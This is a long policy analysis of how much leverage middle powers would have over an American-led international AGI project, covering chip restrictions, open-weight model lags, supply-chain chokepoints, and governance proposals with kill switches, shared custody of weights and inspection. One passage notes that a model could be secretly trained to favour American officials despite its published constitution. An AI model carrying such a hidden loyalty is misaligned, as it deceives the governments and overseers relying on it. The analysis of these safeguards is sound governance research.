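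A similar dispute over chips began in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close allies buy advanced AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries. The caps applied to 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland. The Commission objected that selling to the whole EU was in America's own interest, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. American companies had also opposed both the chip rule and the order to Anthropic, so the end of these restrictions is only weak evidence that European objections had any effect.

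### Using open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computers can run it. A closed model runs only on computers its developer controls or approves. Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model, a foreign government cannot have it switched off.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points, but the increase is too small to show that the gap is widening.

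The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the best of them. Epoch's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test using photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. These figures come from narrower tests than the four-month average, so they are not directly comparable with it. But the cyber result matters more to a government worried about another cut-off, because cybersecurity was central to the June order.

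*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it, while the best American model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 had matched an American model released only 3.4 months earlier, so a short lag in months can coincide with a large gap in scores.

Public tests may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's general estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. The analysis also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may reach open models through outside companies that run them badly.

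A lag of this size may not matter for much ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), judged the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and office tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. A finance ministry that wants help with software could decline to join an AGI project and lose little.

A government outside the project would lose more from the same lag if progress sped up. An 8-point gap over four months implies progress of about 2 points a month. If the pace doubled, a four-month lag would mean a 16-point gap. Close to AGI, a few months might separate a useful assistant from a system that can do most research, so the government's outside option could get worse even if the lag stayed the same.

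Open-weight models also depend on decisions by a few companies, and the leading models named above are all Chinese. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the cut-off that nobody should count on companies continuing to publish their weights, and that Europe therefore needs several providers of its own. A downloaded model would keep working if publication stopped, but it would fall further behind newer models every month.

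Some open-weight progress may rely on access to closed American models. Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. American officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, which Beijing denies. If the accusation is right, an AGI project that kept its models secret would slow the open-weight models that outsiders were relying on. Joining the project would then look better by comparison, even though its terms had not improved.

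### Building alone

More than 60 countries have published national AI strategies, but only a handful have backed them by investing in computing they control, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026).

American private investment in AI reached almost $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's, according to Stanford University figures in the Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). These figures exclude government money, which probably matters more in China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power alone can match either country's AI capabilities.

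The United Arab Emirates has one of the largest computing plans outside the United States and China. Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster inside a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. As of October 2026, its first 200 megawatts were due online by the end of the year. The Emirati company G42 is building the cluster, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, using Nvidia's chips. The project therefore makes the country more important to American companies without giving it computing power it could easily use against Washington's wishes.

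In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI. The headline figure was €30 billion, but Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. If so, the United States could restrict the chips even if Europe paid for the data centres in full.

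Europe's best-known model developer is the French company Mistral. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in June that it had "fallen far behind" over the past two years, and that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity a new competitor would need. Mistral was then seeking €3 billion from investors, according to a Politico report carried by 24 Chasa's *Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. That would be roughly 1% of a year's private investment in American AI.

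European politicians nevertheless responded to the cut-off by calling for their own frontier models, meaning models as capable as any in the world, according to Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*. Researchers disagreed about whether Europe should try. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chip design. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Röttger's proposal requires less money, but it works only if Europe has trade leverage.

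### Combining with other middle powers

The most concrete plan for a joint project came on 2 December 2026, less than six months after the cut-off. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which will pool public computing capacity and private investment in a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027.

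The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion, but not all of it is cash. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. One founding partner, the chipmaker AMD, is American. The seven governments are still studying whether to provide 100 million hours of computing a year on graphics processors, the chips used for AI.

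Those hours would keep about 11,400 processors running around the clock. If each one drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, they would need about 17 megawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. The private contribution averages €160 million a year, less than a thousandth of American private investment in 2025. Comparing one laboratory with a whole industry is unfair, but the difference is too large for the EFAI to be a rival AGI project at its present size.

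The laboratory's founders may not intend it to be one. They want it to study models of the physical world, simulation and new training methods, which are too expensive for a university team to research and too far from profit for most investors. A discovery there might let Europe catch up with less computing power. That is a reasonable bet, but a government cannot threaten to rely on such a discovery before someone has made it.

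Other European plans have larger headline figures and focus more on industry. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries plan to direct more than €10 billion into industrial AI. At the Paris summit where the EFAI began, Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to develop European computing capacity. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. The Commission is also preparing a fund that could buy stakes in AI and chip companies. These are mostly promises and proposals, and some of the money may be counted more than once.

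Outside Europe, cooperation is at an earlier stage. Project Tapestry, run by the AI Alliance, an industry group, aims to let institutions in different countries train models together without moving their data. The AI Alliance's press release *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) reports two trials, which used four sites in all. In one, India's government-backed BharatGen trained a model jointly with Monash University in Australia. The trials show that the method can work on a small scale. Frontier training requires far more computing, and slow connections between distant sites become a greater problem as models grow.

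Middle powers have also begun to coordinate on policy. In autumn 2026 Norway and Finland led 20 countries and the EU in a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build the technology as well as govern it. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the joint statement as only a call to action and notes that Britain did not sign.

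These groups could still give their members some leverage before producing a competitive model, as the unfinished Symphonie satellites did for Europe at the Intelsat talks. But a joint laboratory with about 11,400 processors is less of a concern for Washington than a European satellite system was. The seven founders could change that by adding money or members, and the EFAI's consortium is open to other states.

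### Aligning with China

China offers cheap open-weight models, investment and a voice in its new World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan and 28 other countries, including Russia and Pakistan, were the organisation's initial founders in 2026. Three weeks earlier, Kazakhstan's AI minister had gone to Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure AI supply chains, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*.

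Kazakhstan has reasons to want ties with both the United States and China. It signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, while Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. But the US State Department has warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica if they participate substantially in initiatives with a competing vision. If Washington enforces this, states that align with China will lose American chips and investment.

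The benefits of aligning with China are less clear. Any country can download GLM-5.3 without joining a Chinese organisation, so aligning with China adds little to the open-weight option unless China also supplies chips, data centres or access to unpublished models. A government would also replace one dependence with another, as The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* argues. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in December that both China and the United States had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year.

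Several wealthy states have moved towards the American group. On 15 November 2026, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. The text, reposted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to set up working groups and affirms that they should cooperate to protect sensitive technologies. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*.

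The declaration mostly sets out principles rather than committing money. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and questions how the signatories will pay for and monitor their commitments. Signing also does not prove that a government has given up its alternatives. Germany and the Netherlands were expected to sign within weeks of launching the EFAI, and India takes part in Project Tapestry. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groups.

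### What partners could withhold

A state with poor alternatives may still have leverage if the project needs something from it. Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that holding a supply-chain chokepoint, where few others can provide the same thing, is valuable in almost every future they consider. The table gives rough estimates of how quickly a refusal would affect an American project and how much it would harm the state that refused.

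| Contribution | Main holders | Time before a refusal hurts | Cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Months for maintenance and parts, a year or more for new machines | Lost sales and American retaliation |
| Advanced AI chips | Taiwan | Weeks to months | Lost exports and perhaps American military protection |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Weeks to months | Lost exports, with some orders going to an American rival |
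| Electricity and sites | Gulf states and other hosts | Hours for a running data centre, years for a planned one | Idle data centres and no further chips |
| Capital | Gulf states and other large investors | The next round of funding | Lost returns |
| Customers | European Union | Months, because new trade measures need approval | Local firms lose useful tools |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to print circuits onto the most advanced chips. It sells most of these machines to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, so if the Dutch government blocked sales to put pressure on the United States, it would hurt those countries first. Machines already in factories would keep working for a time. ASML also depends on American parts, including a light source made in California, and Washington has used such dependence to press the Netherlands to restrict sales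 to China. Blocking sales could do great damage to an AGI project, but the United States could retaliate by doing similarly serious harm to ASML.

Taiwan could soon delay new data centres by halting chip shipments, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. But a threat to do so would not be very credible, because Taiwan relies on American support against China. It would be unlikely to risk that support over a dispute about an AGI project's rules, unless it thought that the project itself threatened its security. A halt will also have less effect as TSMC's factories in Arizona expand.

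High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. The third large producer, the American company Micron, could not replace both at short notice, so there would be a shortage if South Korea refused to export the memory. But South Korea, too, depends on its alliance with the United States for its defence.

If suppliers refused to sell the project more chips and memory, those it already had would keep working. Suppliers therefore have the most leverage while the project still needs to expand, and less once it has enough computing power. A country that hosts one of the project's data centres can switch it off at once, but this would seriously hurt the project only if much of its computing were in that country. The United States would probably keep the most important work at home.

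OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to help pay for training and data centres, which gives Europe limited leverage, according to The Decoder. A project funded by Congress would need that revenue less, so Europe might have less leverage over it. Europe also reacts slowly. Its law against economic coercion normally gives the Commission up to four months just to examine a case, while the order to Anthropic took effect within hours.

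The suppliers would be more powerful together. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all refused to supply American companies, those companies could not simply move their orders from one country to another, and Washington would find it harder to punish all three. But each country would be tempted to let the others refuse and face the consequences. South Korea has already signed an American-led declaration on protecting these supply chains, and as of November the Netherlands was expected to sign too.

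### Whose exit would be a real threat

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and perhaps Japan, which supplies important chipmaking materials and equipment, could do the most harm by refusing to cooperate. A threat to refuse would be credible only over something very serious, because carrying it out would hurt them so much. But they do not have to make the threat openly, because an American government that needs a steady supply of chips and machines has a reason to consult them before it overrides a project's rules.

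France, Germany, Britain and Canada could credibly stay out of a project that mainly offered early access to commercial AI. Models four to eight months behind would do much of the same work, and these governments could pay to run them. They have no comparable alternative for the most advanced military or cyber systems. If the project offered those, leaving would hurt them more than it would hurt the United States, at least until joint European efforts become much larger.

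The Gulf states could withhold future money and sites without giving up much, but their own data centres need American chips. Their threat to withhold support would be stronger if China could supply enough chips of similar quality. Countries such as Kazakhstan can leave more easily, because open-weight models already come closer to meeting their needs. Most of these countries could leave individually with little effect on the United States, but losing several to China would weaken its claim to lead a broad coalition.

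The worked example from the formal models shows how the capability gap would affect members without a chokepoint. As before, a period of membership is worth 10 without an override and −10 with one. Suppose that relying on open-weight models is worth 10, less 1 for each month those models trail the project. This rate is invented, and the true loss might come suddenly instead of month by month.

| Open-weight lag | Value of staying out | Highest share of overrides a member accepts |
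|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 20% |
| 8 months | 2 | 40% |
| 12 months | −2 | 60% |

If the gap narrowed, the United States would therefore have to show more restraint to keep these members. But the project would also become less valuable to everyone, so the United States might care less about keeping them. If the gap were very small, a government could leave easily but would gain little by threatening to.

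A widening gap would affect governments unevenly. Those that can offer only political support or a share of the cost would have to accept more overrides, because the alternative would be to fall far behind. Suppliers would keep their leverage for as long as the project needed new machines, chips and memory. Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect the United States to have both the incentive and the ability to restrict access if progress is fast and the gap is large, and they think a place in the supply chain may then be the best protection for some middle powers. The United States could treat a few suppliers well, override the rules in ways that harm everyone else, and still keep the project running.

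## How tight the limits would be at each stage of an AGI project

Partners could refuse to join an AGI project, stop supplying it during construction, or object after it has succeeded. How much each of these actions would restrain the United States depends partly on the rules the members sign. Those rules might resemble two detailed proposals, one for a treaty organisation in which governments hold votes and one for a company in which foreigners hold shares.

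### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill describes the treaty organisation in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium, and expects many of the details to be wrong. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is to give other countries meaningful influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day.

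The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both buy in later.

Votes would follow equity, the ownership stakes that members pay for. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments and to private investors, whose equity would carry no votes.

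Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty, these include the choice of company to build the AI, constraints on the model's constitution (the written principles that govern its behaviour), the deployment of a model, the release of its weights, treaty amendments and enforcement. In MacAskill's summary, two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

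Members could train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ calculations only if the project approved and could verify that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Non-members that respected the limit would get restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

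Several provisions are meant to stop the United States from seizing the finished system. Half of the computing power would be in other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six founders to agree. These terms would be temporary, and members would have to settle permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

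### What 52% of the votes would mean

In the lending model of Malis and colleagues, other states refuse to join an organisation if the dominant state's vote share is close to half, so they would not join one where it held 52%. Even at the Inter-American Development Bank, the United States has only 30% of the votes.

Requiring a supermajority solves only part of the problem. Malis and colleagues note that their results extend to other voting thresholds only if the dominant state can neither pass nor block a proposal alone. No threshold meets that condition when one state has 52% of the votes. That state can pass proposals alone if the threshold is 52% or lower, and it can block them if the threshold is above 48%. Under MacAskill's two-thirds rule, the United States could not normally make major decisions alone, but it could veto them.

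The harm from an American veto depends on what happens when members fail to agree. If they cannot agree to deploy a model, it stays undeployed, which protects a partner that fears it. But if they cannot agree on a constraint for the model's constitution, the draft treaty does not specify whether training stops or goes ahead without the constraint. Enforcement also needs two-thirds of the vote, and the other members have at most 48%, so they could not vote to enforce the treaty against the United States.

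The United States would also need little help to pass its own proposals. It would be 14.7 percentage points short of two-thirds, so its opponents would need about 70% of the non-American votes to block a proposal. The other eight founders, with 15% between them, could not do so even if they all voted together. Much of the partners' protection therefore depends on the second condition, which would let any four of these founders block a proposal but is missing from the draft treaty.

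The 23% of equity set aside for sale creates another gap in the limits. Before the project sells any of it, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points allocated, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. Its voting share would be the same if private investors bought all 23%, because their equity carries no votes. The United States could therefore make those decisions alone unless the treaty counted unsold and non-voting equity in the total.

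Partners might still join, because exclusion from an AGI project could be much worse than zero, the lowest value the lending model allows for staying out. Suppose the United States supports 60% of proposals, and proposals chosen only to please it cost the partners an average of 2 each. Membership is then worth −1.2 per proposal. Partners would refuse to join if staying out were worth 0, but would accept if it were worth −5.

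### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes something closer to the present system. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and would encourage people, funds and governments worldwide to buy shares. No single foreign country could own more than perhaps 20%.

Owning shares would not guarantee much control. Bostrom suggests that companies could issue some shares with one vote, some with 10 and some with 1,000. Suppose foreigners own 9,900 one-vote shares and Americans own 100 1,000-vote shares. Foreigners then have 99% of the shares but only about 9% of the votes.

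The US government would not need votes, because it makes the laws. It could block a product, restrict sales abroad or halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. These powers are part of the design, so using them would not be an override. Nationalising the company or forcing foreigners to sell their shares would be one if the government had promised not to.

Bostrom argues that American property law may protect foreigners better than a treaty would. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, the new law prevails in American courts and the treaty partner has no remedy there.

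Compensation can replace lost money but not lost control, as Bostrom's example of a broken treaty shows. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux Nation in 1876–77, and in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded $100 million in compensation. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A government that bought shares to influence how AGI is used would have a similar complaint if it lost that influence and received only money.

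Exit is also a weaker threat for a shareholder than for a member state. A shareholder leaves by selling to someone else, so the company keeps the money it has already raised. Investors can withhold money only by refusing to buy new shares. But Bostrom expects the model to create domestic opposition to a US override, because wealthy and politically influential Americans would own shares too.

### Before partners join

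At founding, a partner can still refuse to join without losing much. In the worked example from the formal models, the partner accepts overrides in up to 30% of periods, because each override spoils only one period. An AGI project might have only one override that matters, such as the United States taking sole control of the finished system. The limit is then better read as the highest chance of that override ever happening that the partner would accept, with each payoff covering its whole membership.

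If the partner would lose 200 instead of 10 from such an override, the highest chance of an override it will accept is (10 − 4)/(10 + 200), or about 3%. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 0.3% a year. No foreign ministry could estimate the risk so precisely, so a partner in this position would probably insist on strong safeguards or stay out.

The result changes a great deal with the other two payoffs.

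| Benefit without an override | Payoff with an override | Value of staying out | Highest acceptable chance of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 4 | 30% |
| 10 | −200 | 4 | 3% |
| 10 | −200 | −5 | 7% |
| 100 | −200 | 4 | 32% |
| 10 | −200 | −150 | 76% |

If the project promises benefits of 100, the partner accepts about as much risk as a borrower in the original example. It accepts far more risk if staying out is nearly as bad as an override. The danger of an American takeover therefore makes partners cautious about joining only if staying out would protect them. It would not protect them if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it acted as a world government, a possibility that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers.

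The United States must also prefer the project to going alone. If the whole period of membership counts as one period of the earlier example, a 3% limit requires an override to carry a penalty of at least 9.7 for the United States, and the project is then worth about 5.0 to it. If going alone were worth 5.2, there would be no project. If staying out is worth −150 to the partner, the minimum penalty falls to 2.4, and the project can be worth as much as 7.9 to the United States. A joint project is therefore easiest to form when its partners most fear being left out, which is also when they are least able to demand protection.

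MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate, so that the United States could not sign them up one at a time. He argues that their threats might not need to be very credible, because they would be asking for little. That is plausible, but such modest demands would also leave them with little protection.

An earlier agreement to limit AI could give some states more leverage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers restrictions that would end once states had created a joint project. If the agreement required a particular state to belong to that project, that state could greatly influence how long the restrictions lasted. The United States could not lawfully go ahead without that state, although this would matter only while the United States honoured the agreement.

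### While construction continues

Once work begins, partners can threaten to stop contributing. In the repeated-game formula, the loss of all future cooperation deterred any one-time gain below 45, but that figure assumed cooperation without end. If the project needs its partners for only n more periods, the restraining sum is

dV(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d),

where V is again the value of each period of cooperation to the United States and d the weight it puts on the next period. With V = 5 and d = 0.9, the sum shrinks as completion approaches.

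| Periods for which the project still needs its partners | Largest gain the threat can deter |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 4.5 |

If taking control were worth 15, the United States would hold back with four periods left but not with three. Partners that could foresee this might stop contributing one period before the takeover. The United States would then have less to lose, so it might take control even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so cooperation could fail from the start. This failure is less likely if nobody knows exactly when the project will stop needing its partners.

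Money would be the easiest contribution to replace. MacAskill projects that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The other founders' 15% would then come to $150 billion, and a US government that believed AGI was close could probably find that money elsewhere.

Chips and chipmaking machines would be harder to replace, but suppliers could give away their leverage early. MacAskill's reasons for the United States to join include first claim on new chips, guaranteed deliveries and perhaps exclusive supply. If a stockpile lets the project run for five periods without new deliveries, a refusal to supply it starts to harm the project only in the sixth. The restraining sum in the original formula then falls from 45 to about 27.

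Researchers could also restrain the government. MacAskill thinks that some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a purely national project, and that foreign researchers might worry about helping the United States become wholly dominant. If many of them threatened to resign over an override, Washington would risk losing them before any other government acted. The threat would matter less as AI systems took over more of the research.

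### After success

If the finished system can do much of what the partners used to contribute, the value to the United States of each further period of cooperation might fall from 5 to 0.5. With d still at 0.9, the restraining sum would then drop from 45 to 4.5.

The gain from an override may also have grown by then, because the United States would be taking control of a working system instead of an unfinished one. If the gain rises from 15 to 60, it goes from a third of the restraining sum to more than 13 times that sum, which has itself shrunk. In an extreme case that Forethought describes and calls speculative, superintelligent AI lets its owner automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival. Such an owner would need almost nothing from its partners.

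The closest precedent is the atomic bomb, which the United States developed with help from Britain and Canada. As Bostrom recounts, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation would continue after the war unless both sides decided to end it. In 1946, with the bomb built, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended this cooperation. Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense.

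These events fit the formula, because the United States ended the cooperation once it needed its allies much less. But they are a single case, and the Senate had not ratified the wartime agreements. The end of the war had also removed the emergency that united the allies. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and close nuclear cooperation resumed in 1958, twelve years after it ended. AGI partners might not have that long to recover their position, especially if the first system could prevent others from being built.

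If an override is irreversible, partners also can't learn from it in time to protect themselves. A country that finds the IMF more biased than it expected can build up reserves before the next crisis. But a partner in an AGI project might not discover how far the United States would go until threatening to leave had become useless.

Some overrides can be reversed. The American order of June 2026 delayed foreign access to Anthropic's models, and the government later lifted the restrictions. But changing a powerful system to obey only American officials might be irreversible. Partners could therefore accept some risk of delays and save most of their bargaining power for decisions about who controls the system.

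### Overrides that partners cannot see

The threat to end cooperation works only if partners notice an override. If they have a 20% chance of noticing, the expected loss to the United States during construction falls from 45 to 9, and the expected loss after success falls from 4.5 to 0.9.

Partners could easily miss an override of the rules on access. A partner government can test the model it receives, but it may not know whether American agencies have a better one. Forethought notes in a discussion of its Intelsat study that Intelsat shared all its technical information, while an AGI project might share only some. The draft treaty makes deployment a major decision, but does not specify whether using an unreleased model inside the project, or inside one government, counts as deployment.

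Training aims are even harder to check. MacAskill wants the model's constitution to rule out loyalty to any one country or person. All members could read the constitution, but they could not learn from it whether the trained model followed it or whether someone had secretly trained the model to favour American officials.

Security rules could hide both kinds of override. The project would have good reason to keep its weights and methods from spies, but the same rules would also keep partners from seeing what its staff were doing. If Washington excluded foreign inspectors after a suspected leak, partners might not be able to tell whether the emergency was real or an excuse. The draft treaty's list of major decisions does not include data-centre security, so the United States could probably decide such questions alone.

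A company listed on a stock exchange has to publish more than a secret government project does. But Bostrom notes that disclosure could help competitors, and suggests that regulators might waive some disclosure rules. He describes how existing American controls on defence companies can limit foreign investors' votes and access to information. A foreign government that holds shares in an AGI company might therefore receive dividends without learning much about the technology.

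### Would partners really become unnecessary?

The fall from 5 to 0.5 is an assumption, and success might change the partners' position much less. Forethought itself lists the possibility that progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that a software-only burst of progress would be fairly mild.

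Slow progress would give partners time to see their leverage shrinking and ask for better terms. They would still lose some leverage immediately, because a government that expects to need its partners less in the future has less to lose now. If V starts at 5 and everyone expects it to stay constant, the restraining sum today is 45. If they expect V to fall by 5% each period, the sum is about 29, and if they expect it to fall by 20%, the sum is about 13.

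Suppliers might still be necessary, because AI systems run on chips that wear out, and expanding the systems takes more chips. If V fell only to 3, the restraining sum would be 27. Forethought thinks that other countries could keep some balance by threatening to withhold essential chipmaking components from a national project. A system that was good at engineering might help the United States replace foreign suppliers, but the country would still have to build and equip the factories.

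Bringing every supplier into one project could weaken this check. Forethought notes that a consortium containing the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to threaten. As members, the Netherlands and South Korea would keep their leverage over the United States only if the treaty left them free to stop deliveries.

American institutions might also restrain the government. Bostrom argues that developing AGI in a company leaves power divided between that company and the state, and that property law would protect its owners. Opposition from investors, courts or voters would increase what the government loses by an override, even if foreign partners can do nothing. If it added 10, the total loss after the project succeeds would rise from 4.5 to 14.5, enough to deter an override that gains 10 but not one that gains 60. But such opposition might not appear. In 1946, Congress itself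 ended cooperation with the allies.

### What each safeguard would change

The safeguards that MacAskill, Bostrom and others suggest act on different parts of the calculation.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged contributions | Keeps the value of cooperation high during construction | Stops working once the project has enough |
| Shared custody of weights | Reduces the gain from an override | Staff need usable weights to run the model |
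| Hosting in several states | Reduces the gain from an override | The American share may be enough |
| Kill switches | Add an immediate cost to an override | The United States could remove them |
| Inspection | Raises the chance of discovery | Does little if partners cannot respond |
| Renegotiation dates | Help partners act together and ask for better terms | May come after their leverage has gone |

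**Staged contributions.** Partners could deliver chips and money for one training run at a time, and release the next batch only after the project had met its obligations. MacAskill's plan to sell equity in stages partly does this, though its purpose is to finance successive training runs. Small deliveries would keep the project from building up the stockpile that weakened suppliers in the earlier calculation. They might also slow the project, so the United States would be less willing to accept them if it feared a rival.

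**Shared custody.** An established method of splitting an encryption key treats the key as a point on a curve. If the curve is a fifth-degree polynomial, any six other points determine it. If each of the nine founders holds one of those points, any six founders can recover the key, while five learn nothing about it. The United States would therefore need five of the other eight founders to unlock the weights. But six of those eight could unlock them without the United States, which Washington might refuse to accept.

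This method protects stored weights better than weights in use. Computers normally need the weights in usable form to run the model, and half of those computers would be on American soil. If the founders unlocked the weights even once, officials who controlled the buildings might be able to copy them. The officials could also train a replacement model, but that would take time and give partners a chance to respond.

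**Hosting.** If the United States seized the data centres on its territory, it would get about half of the project's computing power. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. If computing power grew in the same proportion, the American half alone could support runs 1.5 to 5 times as large as they would otherwise be. Hosting half of the computers abroad would therefore make a takeover less valuable, but the United States might still have a lead.

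**Kill switches** may be the most credible threat after success, because a partner facing a loss of 200 might well prefer to shut the system down. But if any one of nine governments could do so alone, each could threaten to use its switch in an unrelated dispute. Bostrom proposes that data centres run only while a minimum number of countries keep sending signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of six, it would take four to stop the system.

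MacAskill concedes that the United States might plausibly reject kill switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would then keep control of its own chips, so it would have less to lose. Either kind of switch would also have to survive tampering by engineers in the country it was meant to restrain.

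**Inspection.** Rivals have developed verification methods together before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty on nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which has 187 member states, later developed a network of more than 330 facilities to detect nuclear explosions. Distant instruments can record the waves from an underground explosion but can't detect the aims of a training run, so inspectors would need access to the data centres, the training records and the model itself.

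Raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 80% would increase the expected loss from 9 to 36 during construction, but only from 0.9 to 3.6 after success. Inspection is therefore most useful while partners still have something to withhold, or if it triggers a working kill switch.

A fixed renegotiation date brings partners into negotiations together, as it did at Intelsat. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill goes further and argues that major new institutions should lapse unless members reauthorise them. One reason to leave the permanent terms until after AGI, according to Forethought, is that people will design better institutions once they have thought longer and can use AI to help.

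But MacAskill's deadline could fall as late as five years after success, when partners might have little left to bargain with. They would be in a stronger position if the treaty had to be renegotiated before each much larger training run. They would also have more leverage if only their own commitments expired, such as their promises to supply chips and not to train rival models, while the limits on American control stayed in force. If the whole treaty expired, the United States would be free of its obligations too.
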